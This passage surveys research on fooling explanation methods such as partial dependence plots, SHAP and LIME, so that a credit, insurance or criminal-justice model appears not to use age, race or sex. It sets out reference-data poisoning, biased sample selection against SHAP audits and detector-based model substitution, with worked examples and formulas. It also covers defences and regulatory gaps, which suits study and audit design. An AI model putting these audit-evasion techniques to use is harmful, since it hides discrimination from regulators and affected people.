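The researchers conclude that more complex models are easier to attack. Their results for gradient boosting, which adds decision trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, support this well. As the number of trees rose from 10 to 320, the distance grew from 57 to 210 on Friedman's problem and from 1 to 321 on the heart data. For random forests, however, the distance barely changed on Friedman's problem and fell from 62 to 13 on the heart data. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that overly simple models can also be unstable. A simpler explanation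 is that a random forest averages independently grown trees, so adding more makes its predictions smoother and the number of trees is a poor measure of its complexity.

They also trained neural networks on data with up to eight extra columns of random noise and attacked them with the gradient method. For a network with three layers of 32 units, eight noise columns raised the distance from 98 to 176 on Friedman's problem and from 41 to 227 on the heart data. The network had presumably learned accidental interactions between the noise and the explained feature, which gave the attacker more columns to exploit. But in a network with a single layer of 128 units, the distance on Friedman's problem fell from 54 to 39.

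### What happens to explanations for individual patients

The attack doesn't change the model, so every real patient's prediction, gradient and ICE curve stays the same. Averaging the real patients' ICE curves would therefore give the original PD curve. An auditor who drew ICE curves from the altered file would not notice a conflict, because the altered patients' curves average to the false PD curve.

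SHAP attributions do change if the developer computes them against the altered data, even in a model with no interactions, such as the bank's. Suppose the bank adds 5,000 euros to every debt in its reference data. The PD curve for age drops by 10 points but keeps its 15-point step, so its shape doesn't reveal the change. The rejected applicant, who owes 13,000 euros, now appears to owe less than the average of 15,000. The attribution for debt was −6 points in the original letter and is +4 points in the new one. The attributions for age and income stay the same.

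In a model with interactions, the attribution for age would normally change too, because SHAP combines PD values. An attacker can also target the attributions directly. Baniecki and Biecek did this with a similar method in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*.

Some versions of SHAP are immune to this. For decision-tree models, path-dependent Tree SHAP uses counts of training cases stored in the trees. Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a software tutorial, notes that this removes the need for separate reference data. Altering only the audit file would therefore leave these attributions unchanged.

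### How much LIME depends on reference data

LIME also uses reference data, but much less of the information in it. According to the LIME documentation, the version for tables computes the mean, standard deviation and quartile boundaries of each numerical column in the developer's data, and the frequency of each category. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed how the default settings use these statistics when all features are numerical. To create an artificial person, LIME picks one of the four quartile ranges at random for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that range. It then fits a linear model whose inputs record whether each feature of the artificial person is in the same range as the real person's. Because LIME draws each feature separately, the artificial people don't reflect correlations in the reference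 data.

Some attacks on PD therefore don't affect LIME at all. Reshuffling the $x_3$ column reversed the PD curve in the earlier example, but it changes no column's statistics, so LIME's explanations would stay the same apart from random sampling error. Shifting a column's values does affect them. When LIME gives all artificial people nearly equal weight, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the attribution to feature *j* is

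$$\beta_j = \tfrac{4}{3}\big(E[f \mid \text{same quartile range for } j] - E[f]\big)$$

where *E* is an average over the artificial people. For the model $x_1x_2$, this makes the attribution to $x_1$ proportional to the average of $x_2$. Moving that average from 1 to −1 would reverse the attribution, just as it reverses the PD curve. Altered data could also push a quartile boundary past the patient's own value, which can change the explanation abruptly.

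A developer may not need to alter a dataset to do this. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the data given to LIME need not be the data that trained the model, and LIME's documentation describes an option to enter the statistics directly. Another option centres the artificial people on the person whose prediction is being explained. This makes the explanation depend less on the reference data, but the spread of the artificial values still appears to come from the supplied statistics.

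### Limits and later work

The attack assumes that the auditor doesn't have the original data. Baniecki and colleagues state this assumption and suggest healthcare audits and research review as settings where it might hold. Their loss function doesn't penalize implausible patient records or a shift in the average prediction, so an altered file could contain signs of tampering. They propose adding such a penalty, which would make the attack harder to detect but presumably weaker.

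They altered only continuous columns because their method works by making small changes. For the same reason, they left out Adult and COMPAS, two datasets common in fairness research that consist mainly of categorical features. Their results therefore provide little evidence about data where an attacker would have to change someone's occupation or marital status outright.

The datasets were also small, although the researchers note that analysts often compute PD and SHAP on only 100 to 1,000 rows. A larger dataset wouldn't prevent the attack, because the total variation limit depends on the share of people altered, not their number. It would, however, make a strange curve harder to attribute to chance.

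More recent work suggests that a developer could mislead people without falsifying any records. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that ordinary choices, such as grouping ages into bins or encoding race in a particular way, can change the importance that SHAP assigns to a feature, and warns that someone could use this to hide discrimination.

ALE plots remain largely untested against altered data. Baniecki and colleagues left them for future work in 2021, and the 2024 experiments with altered data did not include them. ALE may be easier to manipulate in places. With 300 patients and 10 equally filled intervals, each patient has a weight of 1/300 at every point of a PD curve, but 1/30 in one interval of an ALE plot. An attacker could change the slope between ages 50 and 55 by altering only the patients in that range. Heiß and colleagues found that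 ALE is similarly more sensitive than PD to small samples because its error depends on how many people fall in each interval. They also showed that this sampling error disappears for features without interactions, so an attacker would again need a model with interactions.

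## SHAP audits changed by selecting the reference sample

The attack on PD plots edits records, and an auditor might notice that some of them are false. A company can avoid this risk by submitting only genuine records and choosing which ones to submit. Laberge and colleagues used this approach to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, from a SHAP audit without changing the model or any records. Baniecki and Biecek still class biased sampling as data poisoning because it changes the data behind the explanation.

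### The audit

Laberge and colleagues consider a company that keeps its model and data private. An auditor first asks for the model's output for everyone in the dataset and each person's group, but not their other features. The difference between the two groups' average outputs is the demographic parity gap.

If the gap is large, the company can reply that this doesn't prove the model uses the sensitive feature. For example, Laberge and colleagues simulated an employer hiring for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. The employer chose people by height and muscle mass, and therefore hired 73% of the men and 11% of the women. A model trained on these decisions would have a wide gap even if it ignored sex.

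The auditor, who can run the model on any input, therefore uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features. This requires complete records, but for privacy reasons the company agrees to share those of only *M* people from each group. Some explainers in the SHAP library also limit the sample, drawing only 100 people at random from any larger reference dataset.

Let $\phi_s(x,z)$ be the attribution of feature *s* when SHAP compares one person *x* with one reference person *z*. Here SHAP switches features from *z*'s values to *x*'s. The global Shapley value is the signed average over all pairs, with *x* from the disadvantaged group's sample $S_0$ and *z* from the other group's sample $S_1$:

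$$\Phi_s = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{x \in S_0}\sum_{z \in S_1}\phi_s(x,z)$$

For each pair, the attributions of all *d* features add up to $f(x) - f(z)$. Averaging both sides over all pairs gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Phi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x \in S_0} f(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{z \in S_1} f(z)$$

The right-hand side is the demographic parity gap, apart from sampling error. If the sensitive feature accounts for much of the gap, the auditor blocks the model. If other features account for it, the company can argue that those features are acceptable grounds for a decision.

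### Choosing whom to submit

The company draws $S_0$ honestly and manipulates only $S_1$. For each person $z_j$ in the reference group, it computes $c_j$, the average attribution of the sensitive feature when SHAP compares the people in $S_0$ with $z_j$ alone. If the company then draws reference people with unequal probabilities $\omega_j$, the global value it can expect is

$$\Phi_s(\omega) = \sum_j \omega_j\, c_j$$

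This is linear in the weights, so the company only has to move weight away from people with a large negative $c_j$. If it moves too much, however, the model's outputs for the sample will no longer resemble those for the whole group. Laberge and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance *W*, the smallest total amount by which the outputs must shift to turn the original distribution into the new one. For a negative attribution, the company solves

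$$\min_{\omega}\; -\sum_j \omega_j\, c_j + \lambda\, W(\omega)$$

A large λ keeps the sample close to an honest one, while a small λ allows more manipulation.

This is a minimum-cost-flow problem, the kind planners solve to ship goods through a network as cheaply as possible, with sampling weight in place of goods. Everyone starts with an equal share of the weight. Moving weight from person *i* to person *j* adds λ times the difference between their outputs to the total to be minimized, and weight that ends up on person *j* adds $-c_j$. Known algorithms solve the problem in time proportional to roughly the 2.5th power of the group's size. That was too slow for larger datasets, so Laberge and colleagues solved it for five random subsamples of 2,000 people and averaged the weights.

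Like the attack on PD curves, this one works only if the feature interacts with other features. In the bank's original model, every $c_j$ for age is −15 when the auditor compares young applicants with older ones, so every weighted average of them is also −15.

### An example with four reference people

Suppose the bank instead deducts the 15 points only from people under 25 who owe at least 10,000 euros. The auditor explains the scores of two young applicants. The rejected applicant earns 36,000 euros, owes 13,000 and scores 45. The other earns 30,000, owes 5,000 and scores 70.

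SHAP switches debt before age in half of the possible orders, so the effect of age depends on the young applicant's debt in those orders and on the reference person's debt in the rest. The rejected applicant's attribution for age is therefore −15 against someone with high debt and −7.5 against someone with low debt. For the other young applicant, the values are −7.5 and 0. Averaging the two applicants' values gives the $c_j$ in the table.

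| Older reference person | Income (thousands) | Debt (thousands) | Score | $c_j$ for age | Honest weight | Weight at λ = 2 | Weight at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | 66 | −11.25 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 26 | 4 | 68 | −3.75 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 56 | 15 | 76 | −11.25 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| D | 30 | 5 | 70 | −3.75 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

With unmanipulated weights, age accounts for −7.5 points of a gap of −12.5. Moving A's weight to B brings age's value 7.5 points closer to zero per unit of weight moved and changes the score by 2, so the move is worthwhile when λ is below 3.75. Moving C's weight to D has the same effect on age's value but changes the score by 6, so it is worthwhile only when λ is below 1.25. At λ = 2, only the first move is worthwhile, and the global value for age shrinks to −5.625. At λ = 1, both are, and it shrinks to −3.75, half its original size.

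The gap hardly changes. At λ = 1 it is −11.5, because the older group's average score falls only from 70 to 69. But debt's attribution goes from 0 to −12.75 and income's from −5 to +5, so the auditor would conclude that young applicants score lower because of their debts.

### The auditor's tests

The auditor already has the outputs for the whole dataset and can check whether the submitted people look like a random draw. Laberge and colleagues gave their auditor two tests to run on each group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the submitted sample with a random sample that the auditor draws from the full list of outputs. For every possible output *t*, it takes the share of each sample at or below *t*, and its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares:

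$$KS = \max_t\, |\hat F_{\text{submitted}}(t) - \hat F_{\text{random}}(t)|$$

The Wald test compares the submitted sample's mean output with the mean μ of the whole group, measured in standard errors, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's outputs:

$$\text{Wald} = \frac{\bar f_{\text{submitted}} - \mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

The auditor runs two tests on each of two groups and sets the threshold for each test at 1.25%, which keeps the total chance of wrongly accusing an honest company below 5%. Laberge and colleagues checked this by running the tests on 1,000 honest draws. The false-alarm rate was between 3.8% and 5.0%, depending on the dataset and type of model.

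Tests with a low false-alarm rate can still miss real differences. By the standard formulas, with 200 people, the Wald test allows the mean output to shift by about 0.18 standard deviations, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test allows the two shares to differ by about 16 percentage points. Both tests also use only the outputs. In the example, the average debt of the older group falls from 9,000 euros to 4,500, but this auditor can't detect the fall without debt figures for the full group.

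The company can also estimate in advance how often the auditor would detect the manipulation. For each value of λ, it draws 100 samples and runs the auditor's tests on them. It then keeps the weights that shrink the attribution most while keeping the detection rate below a chosen limit, which was 10% in Laberge and colleagues' example.

### Results of the attack

Laberge and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets that fairness researchers often use. COMPAS has 6,150 records of criminal offenders in Florida, with race as the sensitive feature. Adult has 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, with gender as the sensitive feature. Marketing has 41,175 customers of a Portuguese bank, and the sensitive feature is whether a customer is between 30 and 60 years old. Communities has 1,994 places in the US, and the sensitive feature is whether at least 90% of residents are white. The researchers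 attacked neural networks, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, but only the tree-based models on Marketing and Communities, because exact SHAP is too slow for other models with so many features.

The experiments included 46 attacks with samples of 200. The median reduction in the sensitive feature's attribution was about 90% on COMPAS and Marketing and about 50% on Adult and Communities. The most successful attacks on Adult and Communities also reached 90%, so results varied widely between models and data splits. In one attack on Adult, gender moved from the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative.

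Laberge and colleagues report that the audit consistently failed to detect the fraud. This is partly a result of the study's design, since they kept only attacks that rarely triggered the audit's two tests. The result is good evidence that these tests fail against a company that knows them, but little evidence about how an auditor with other tests or more data would do.

An attacker may also need to hide more than one feature. In the Adult dataset, marital status and relationship reveal much about gender, so an auditor might treat all three as sensitive. When Laberge and colleagues tried to shrink the SHAP attributions of all three at once, two shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. They describe these results as preliminary.

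Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied a better-equipped opponent, a supervisory authority that has the full dataset and runs seven tests, some of which also compare people's features. The attacker wants to raise the disparate impact ratio, the lower group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the higher group's. Among other methods, they tried the stealthily biased sampling of Fukuchi and colleagues, which Laberge and colleagues had adapted for SHAP. On the Adult dataset, only 5 of 10,000 samples drawn this way passed all seven tests, and all five contained 10% of the data rather than 20%. The best method that Lafargue and colleagues devised raised the ratio undetected from 0.30 to 0.54 with 10% samples, but only to 0.42 with 20% samples.

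These figures don't apply directly to SHAP. An attack on the disparate impact ratio has to change the sample's outcomes, whereas the SHAP attack is meant to leave them unchanged, so it may need less distortion. The figures still suggest that an auditor would gain a lot from larger samples and from tests that include features.

### Random search and the genetic attack

A simpler way to cheat is to draw many random samples and submit the one that makes the model look best. Laberge and colleagues ran this brute-force method for as long as their own, about 30 to 180 seconds, and it achieved smaller reductions on every dataset. Random samples of size 200 give attributions close to the true value, so finding a very misleading one would take an enormous number of draws.

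Baniecki and Biecek's earlier attack edits the reference records with a genetic algorithm like the one Baniecki and colleagues used on PD plots. According to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, the algorithm changes feature values until the SHAP attributions approach chosen targets.

Laberge and colleagues write that the genetic algorithm leads to systematic detection, but their detailed results are more mixed. The tests caught it quickly on Marketing and Communities. The researchers suspect that the large number of features makes it hard to alter records while keeping them realistic. The tests caught it less often on Adult, but there it reduced the attribution by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours. The comparison also favours the newer attack, because the genetic algorithm again had no penalty for changing the distribution of outputs.

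### How individual attributions change

An individual's attribution against the selected sample uses the same weights as the global value:

$$\phi_s(x;\omega) = \sum_j \omega_j\, \phi_s(x, z_j)$$

If the bank also uses the selected sample for its letters, the attack therefore changes individual explanations too. These are the rejected applicant's attributions in the example, compared with the four older people:

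| | Honest weights | Weights at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | +8 |
| Debt | −11.75 | −24.5 |
| Age | −11.25 | −7.5 |
| Total difference from the reference score | −25 | −24 |

The applicant's score is still 45, but the letter now lists their income as an advantage, and the part due to debt has more than doubled. The other young applicant's attribution for age goes from −3.75 to 0. Here both applicants' attributions for age shrink, but the attack controls only the average, so in other cases some people's attributions could grow.

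The attribution against any single reference person, $\phi_s(x, z_j)$, doesn't depend on the weights. Comparing the rejected applicant with person A gives −15 for age before and after the attack. Reweighting therefore couldn't change a letter that always used the same comparison person, although the bank could choose that person to its own advantage. If the bank used the selected sample only for the audit, the age attributions in the two young applicants' letters would average −7.5, while the audit would show −3.75.

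Baniecki and Biecek's genetic attack affects individual attributions in a similar way, but it edits the records of people in the reference sample, which also changes the comparisons with those people. Laberge and colleagues designed their attack for interventional SHAP and left conditional SHAP for future work.

### Changing how features are encoded

An auditor can prevent these attacks by drawing the sample, but the company may still prepare the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* describes an attack in which the company trains a model on exact ages, then gives the explainer ages grouped into ranges, without changing the model. In a dataset of 46,144 Virginians, dividing ages into 12 equally wide ranges and replacing each age with the median of its range reduced one person's attribution for age from 0.99 to 0.37, and age fell from the most important feature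 to the fifth.

The bank could do this easily. Suppose it sorts ages into "under 50" and "50 and over" and represents the younger range by its median, say 35. The explainer then runs the original scoring model on a 35-year-old instead of the 22-year-old who applied. No one in the reference data appears to be under 25 either, so the attribution for age is zero.

The attack limits such distortions with a fidelity constraint. An explanation counts as faithful if its attributions add up to a score that gives the same decision the model made. The rejected applicant's explanation would fail, because at 35 they would have scored 60 and got the loan. But a 22-year-old who scored 30 would appear to score 45, which is still a rejection, so the explanation would count as faithful while hiding a 15-point penalty. An auditor who compared the attributions with the exact score instead of the decision would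 notice the difference.

An automated search found the age ranges that made age look least important, with fidelity at least as high as that of equally wide ranges. The chosen ranges mostly hid age better than equally wide ones, though the advantage shrank as the number of ranges grew. Between 89% and 97% of explanations were faithful by this measure. In a model that predicts public health insurance coverage, merging the White and Black categories also brought the importance of race close to zero, with 98% of explanations still faithful. This attack directly changes individual attributions, and therefore any global average of them.

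Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, altered the reported outputs instead of selecting the reference sample. Their main algorithm ranks people by score, finds neighbours in the ranking who belong to different groups, and sometimes swaps them so that the person from the favoured group moves up. Repeating this many times keeps the same list of scores but assigns them to different people. In a diabetes dataset with 520 patients, one version reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.47 to almost zero, and the SHAP attribution for gender was effectively zero after the attacks. On German credit data, where the initial gap was only −0.06, several versions widened it. Anyone who knows their own score could also see that the reported one is wrong, a weakness that sample selection doesn't have.

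### Biased sampling for LIME

Popoola and Sheppard credit Lafargue and colleagues with a "stealthy sampling" attack on LIME that gives auditors and affected people explanations based on different neighbourhoods. The paper they cite is about samples that improve the disparate impact ratio, so it doesn't support this description.

Such an attack is still plausible. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that whoever runs LIME chooses its settings and could choose them to make a discriminatory decision look harmless. These settings include the number of artificial people, how LIME draws them, and how quickly their influence fades with distance from the real person. Suppose LIME draws artificial ages for the bank's 22-year-old applicant from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. Only about one artificial person in 700 would be 25 or older, so the fitted coefficient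 for age would be close to zero. A standard deviation of ten years would reveal the age penalty.

Yadav and colleagues propose a cryptographic defence in which the company commits to its model and LIME settings before receiving any queries. For each explanation, the company and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the two numbers determine the artificial people, so neither side can choose a convenient sample. The company also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant check the calculation without seeing the model's parameters. For the neural networks they tested, a proof took at most a minute and a half to create and 0.12 seconds to check. The proof doesn't establish that the settings were sensible, so a company could still commit to a very narrow neighbourhood.

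A similar procedure could protect the SHAP audit. If the company committed to its full dataset and both sides contributed to the random draw, the company could no longer choose which 200 people to submit.

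## Partial dependence plots changed by substituting the model

An auditor can prevent a company from editing or selecting the reference sample by drawing it independently, but the company still supplies the model. It can submit a model that gives the same outputs as the original for real people but different outputs for the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to manipulate explanations of individual decisions, and other researchers later adapted it to PD plots.

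### Detecting an explanation method's queries

Their system consists of a biased model for real people, a harmless model that ignores the sensitive feature, and the detector that chooses between them.

The researchers trained the detector, a random forest, to tell real records from copies altered the way each explanation method alters them. For LIME, they added random noise to every feature. For SHAP, they replaced some features with values from the reference data.

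They tested the attack on COMPAS, Communities and a set of 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased models were extreme because they used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The harmless model used a made-up random feature or, for the German data, the size of the loan payments relative to income. The table shows how often the sensitive feature stopped ranking first in the explanations of held-out cases, and how many predictions stayed the same.

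| Dataset | LIME: sensitive feature displaced | LIME: predictions kept | SHAP: sensitive feature displaced | SHAP: predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME was almost perfect, but the attack on SHAP changed a quarter of the Communities predictions that it was supposed to preserve. The SHAP attack also worked less well when the harmless model used two random features instead of one, displacing race in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the requirement that SHAP attributions add up to a fixed total, which spreads credit over several features when no single one accounts for the output.

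The attack on LIME needed a detector with an F1 score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and then hid race almost completely. The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45, but it improved gradually and needed a very accurate detector to hide race altogether. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing LIME's settings made no difference, so an auditor would have had a better chance of detecting the attack by using both methods.

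These attacks target local explanations, but they change the explanations for so many people that any average of the attributions changes too. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) therefore lists the method as an attack on both local and global SHAP. Several groups have proposed repairs, including *SHLIME* (2025).

### Why a PD plot needs compensating outputs

Harmless outputs for off-data points are not enough to flatten a PD curve, because some of the combinations that PD creates are realistic. For example, a motor insurer's model might predict a 30% chance of a claim for every young driver and 20% for every older one. Of the insurer's customers, 20% are young with new licences, 20% are older with new licences, and 60% are older with decades-old licences. When an analyst sets everyone's age to 20, the customers with new licences become plausible young drivers, but the other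 60% become 20-year-olds with decades of driving experience, who don't exist.

If the insurer returned a neutral 20% for these impossible drivers, the curve at age 20 would still be 24%, because the plausible drivers would stay at 30%. To bring the average down to 20%, the insurer has to return less than 20% for the impossible drivers.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, worked out how much lower. Their combined model is

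$$a(x) = [1 - c(x)]\,f(x) + c(x)\,g(x)$$

where *f* is the original model and *c* is a detector that equals 1 for off-data points and 0 otherwise. The function *g* supplies the compensating outputs. At each value *v* of the plotted feature, let *s* be the share of queries that the detector flags, *r* the average original output on the remaining queries, and *T* the height the attacker wants the curve to have. The altered curve is then $(1-s)\,r + s\,g$, and setting this equal to *T* gives

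$$g(v) = \frac{T(v) - [1-s(v)]\,r(v)}{s(v)}$$

In the insurer's case, 60% of the queries at age 20 are off-data points. The average output on the other 40% is 0.30 and the target is 0.20, so the compensating output is (0.20 − 0.4 × 0.30)/0.6, or about 0.133. At older ages, customers with both kinds of licence exist, so the insurer needs no correction there. The whole curve is then flat at 0.20.

The formula can also give a compensating output that is not a valid probability. If only 20% of the queries were off-data points (s = 0.2), the average on the rest were 0.50 (r = 0.50) and the target were still 0.20, the compensating output would have to be (0.20 − 0.8 × 0.50)/0.2 = −1. With outputs between 0 and 1, the attacker can only reach targets between $(1-s)\,r$ and $(1-s)\,r + s$. That range is 0.12 to 0.72 in the first case and 0.40 to 0.60 in the second. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that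 a compensating output may fall outside the permitted range. The attack is therefore weakest when a feature has a large effect and is only weakly related to the others, which is where an auditor would most want it to fail.

Xin and colleagues trained their detector differently from Slack and colleagues. They used 30 to 100 artificial records for every real one and drew each feature separately, which destroys the relationships between features. They didn't train on the PD queries because that would have labelled the plausible ones as fake. They also drew only values that occur in the real data. They suspect that the earlier attack on LIME succeeded partly because LIME's noise produces values such as fractional ages, which a detector can spot without learning correlations.

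### Falsifying several plots with one model

A developer may want to hide the effects of two features, such as age and vehicle value. An implausible record could come from either feature's plot, and the two plots usually need different compensating outputs, but the model can return only one output for each input.

Xin and colleagues solved this with a second classifier that predicts which feature the analyst has overwritten. They trained it on real records and on the off-data queries from each plot. If it predicts age, the model returns the compensating output for that age, and if it predicts vehicle value, the model returns the output for that value. If it predicts that the analyst has overwritten nothing, the model returns its original output, so a customer whom the first detector flags by mistake may still get the correct prediction.

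When the second classifier picks the wrong plot, the model returns an output meant for the other one, which distorts the curves. The researchers calculated the compensating outputs before training this classifier, so the outputs don't allow for its mistakes. They expected little overlap between the off-data regions for different features, and on the real datasets the joint attack was not noticeably less stable than attacking one plot at a time.

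### Tests on motor insurance and criminal justice

The insurance test used 99,918 French motor policies from the French Institute of Actuaries' 2017 pricing competition. The original model used gradient-boosted trees to predict the number of claims from 14 features. The researchers tried to flatten the curves for the driver's age and the vehicle's value together. Age suits the attack well because it has a correlation of 0.92 with how long the driver has held a licence.

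Both curves were nearly flat on held-out data. Huang's *Why AI interpretations might be lying to you* reproduces a version of the age plot in which the original curve rises with age from about 0.140 to 0.160, while the altered one stays near 0.142. The original effect was small, so this test doesn't show that the attack could hide a severe age penalty. If half the queries were off-data points, hiding a difference of 0.02 would require changing the model's outputs on those points by only 0.04 on average.

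The COMPAS test used a neural network trained on just under 6,000 records to predict whether an offender will reoffend within two years. Before the attack, the PD plots showed lower predicted risk for older people and for Asian and Native American people. The researchers flattened the plots for age and race, even though the dataset was far smaller than the French one and the strongest correlation between age and another feature was only −0.58.

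The attacker has to trade accuracy on the plot against accuracy on real people. The detector gives each input a probability of being off-data, and the attacker chooses the threshold above which the model switches to compensating outputs. A low threshold flags more queries, which makes the target easier to reach, but also flags more real people. Xin and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. They measured the share of held-out people who kept their original output and the accuracy of the attack, defined as

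$$1 - \frac{\lVert PD_{\text{altered}} - T\rVert}{\lVert PD_{\text{original}} - T\rVert}$$

This measure is 1 if the altered curve matches the target and 0 if it is as far from the target as the original curve. One measure generally fell as the other rose, except in the insurance plot for age, where accuracy improved between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 even though the detector flagged fewer queries. The researchers attributed this to the minor role age played in the model. Because the original curve and the target were so close, a slight error has a large effect on the ratio.

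### A simulation with weak correlations

To test whether the attack needs strong correlations, the researchers simulated six features with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair. A correlation this weak is hard to see on a scatter plot, and any five of the features together would explain only about a fifth of the variation in the remaining one. The outcome was the sum of the first five features plus noise, so the sixth had no influence on it.

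The researchers aimed for a flat curve for the first feature, whose true slope is 1, and a slope of 2 for the irrelevant sixth feature. On average, 92.09% of real cases kept their original output over five rounds of testing. The altered curves followed their targets but were visibly bent, which the researchers think happened because the second classifier had difficulty recognising overwritten values near a feature's average.

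This is good evidence that strong correlations aren't necessary, but the simulated model could output any number, and Xin and colleagues say that the attack used extreme compensating outputs. A credit or reoffending model that predicts probabilities could not have returned them. If a bank with 100,000 applicants a year preserved the same share of outputs, about 7,900 applicants would still get an output designed to alter the plot.

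As a side effect, the attack changed permutation importance. Before the attack, the importance of the six features matched their true roles, with the first five roughly equal. Afterwards, the irrelevant sixth feature became considerably more important, and the first feature became less important than the other four that matter. This happened because shuffling creates off-data points, which also trigger the compensating outputs. An auditor who used permutation importance to check the PD plots would have found that the two agreed, because both were wrong in the same direction. The only warning sign was that the importance estimates varied more between shuffles.

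### What changes for individuals

The attack leaves most real people's predictions unchanged, as intended. The people the detector flags by mistake are probably those with unusual combinations of features, such as a driver who passed the test at 50. In the simplest version of the attack, the compensating output is the same for everyone with the same value of the plotted feature, so in a plot for age, such a driver's predicted risk would depend only on age. The overall rate of preserved predictions does not measure how badly the attack affects this minority.

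ICE curves change much more. In the motor insurance example, a young driver's curve is still 0.30 at young ages and 0.20 at older ones. The curve for an older driver with a long-held licence used to show the same 10-point penalty for youth, but it now drops to 0.133 at young ages, as if this driver would have been a better risk at 20. The average of all the curves is flat only because 60% of them now show lower risk at young ages, which offsets the penalty in the rest.

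Such changes are unavoidable. If the outputs for realistic queries stay fixed, the average output for off-data queries has to shift by the change in the PD curve divided by the share of queries that are off-data, so a smaller share requires a larger shift. Here the shift is 0.10/0.6, or about 0.167.

Xin and colleagues plotted the ICE curves for age in the COMPAS model after the attack, and the anomalies were visible only when they plotted every curve. Many analysts reduce clutter by plotting just the 10th and 90th percentiles, but these lines revealed far less, probably because each percentile is calculated separately at each age. Each line therefore joins values from different people and doesn't show any individual's jump. The researchers concede that an attacker might also disguise the jumps. One way would be to vary the compensating output from person to person while keeping the right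 average at each age.

The attack would also change SHAP attributions. Xin and colleagues did not test this, but the example is small enough to calculate by hand. The average output stays at 0.22 because the attack changes no real customer's prediction.

| Customer | Output | Age, before | Age, after | Licence, before | Licence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, new licence | 0.30 | +0.08 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.05 |
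| Older, new licence | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Older, long-held licence | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.003 | 0 | −0.017 |

The young driver's attribution for age falls by 0.05, which is half the fall in the PD curve at that age and follows from the two-feature formula. It doesn't reach zero because the other half of the formula depends on the model's output for the real driver, which the insurer has left unchanged. Most of the attribution moves to the licence, which has no effect on any real customer's prediction. The mean absolute attribution falls from 0.032 to 0.012 for age and rises from 0 to 0.020 for the licence, so the licence would now rank first in the global SHAP ranking.

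The insurer can't avoid this by using unmanipulated reference data, since the false attributions come from the model itself. It could keep them out of customers' letters only by computing the letters' attributions from the original model. The effect on LIME is harder to predict. LIME also generates many implausible records, but it changes several features at once. The failure of LIME-specific attacks against SHAP suggests that a detector built for one method may not work for another.

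The bound that Lin and colleagues proved implies that conditional dependence would be much harder to fool in this way. Xin and colleagues suggest another check, in which the auditor approximates the model with a generalised additive model, a sum of one curve per feature, and compares those curves with the PD plots. A discrepancy would justify suspicion but not prove an attack, because interactions between features can also cause discrepancies.

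### Why US insurance regulators are exposed

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, publishes guidance on reviewing the models that insurers use to price car and home insurance. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), which covers models built from decision trees, advises regulators to obtain at least one plot for every variable and lists PD, ALE and Shapley plots as suitable. It places the plots in its top category of importance, which is for information that a regulator needs to begin a review. The appendix warns that PD calculations assume independence between variables, but doesn't mention that an insurer could exploit this assumption.

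An insurer that chose PD for its plots could therefore meet this part of the guidance with a substituted model. The same applies to variable importance plots, which regulators should also obtain. Xin and colleagues cite a Californian rule that three mandatory factors must carry more weight in car insurance prices than any optional one. They suggest that a version of their attack could make an optional factor look less important than it is, although they found it harder to set a precise target for importance than for a PD curve.

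Other items in the appendix would make the attack riskier. Regulators can ask for a comparison of average predictions and average observed claims for each variable of interest. This comparison uses real customers, so it would show 30% for young drivers and 20% for older ones, while the PD plot shows no difference. The insurer could reply that the gap comes from other features that differ between the groups, which might be true for a model that wasn't built to deceive.

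A correlation matrix would help less, because the appendix recommends one only if concerns remain after the earlier stages of review and, judging by the simulation, weak correlations could be enough for an attack. The 5 to 10 sample records a regulator can request would probably also match the original model if the insurer picked ordinary customers.

The most useful item is full documentation, from which a regulator could reproduce the rate for any theoretical customer. The regulator could enter a 20-year-old with 40 years of driving experience and see an absurdly low prediction. Xin and colleagues assume that the regulator can't inspect the code, and a developer would find it hard to hide a separate detector in a complete set of tree diagrams. But they also describe a version in which the developer retrains a single model on the off-data points and their compensating outputs. This gives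 the developer less control over the plots, but the documentation would then contain only ordinary trees.

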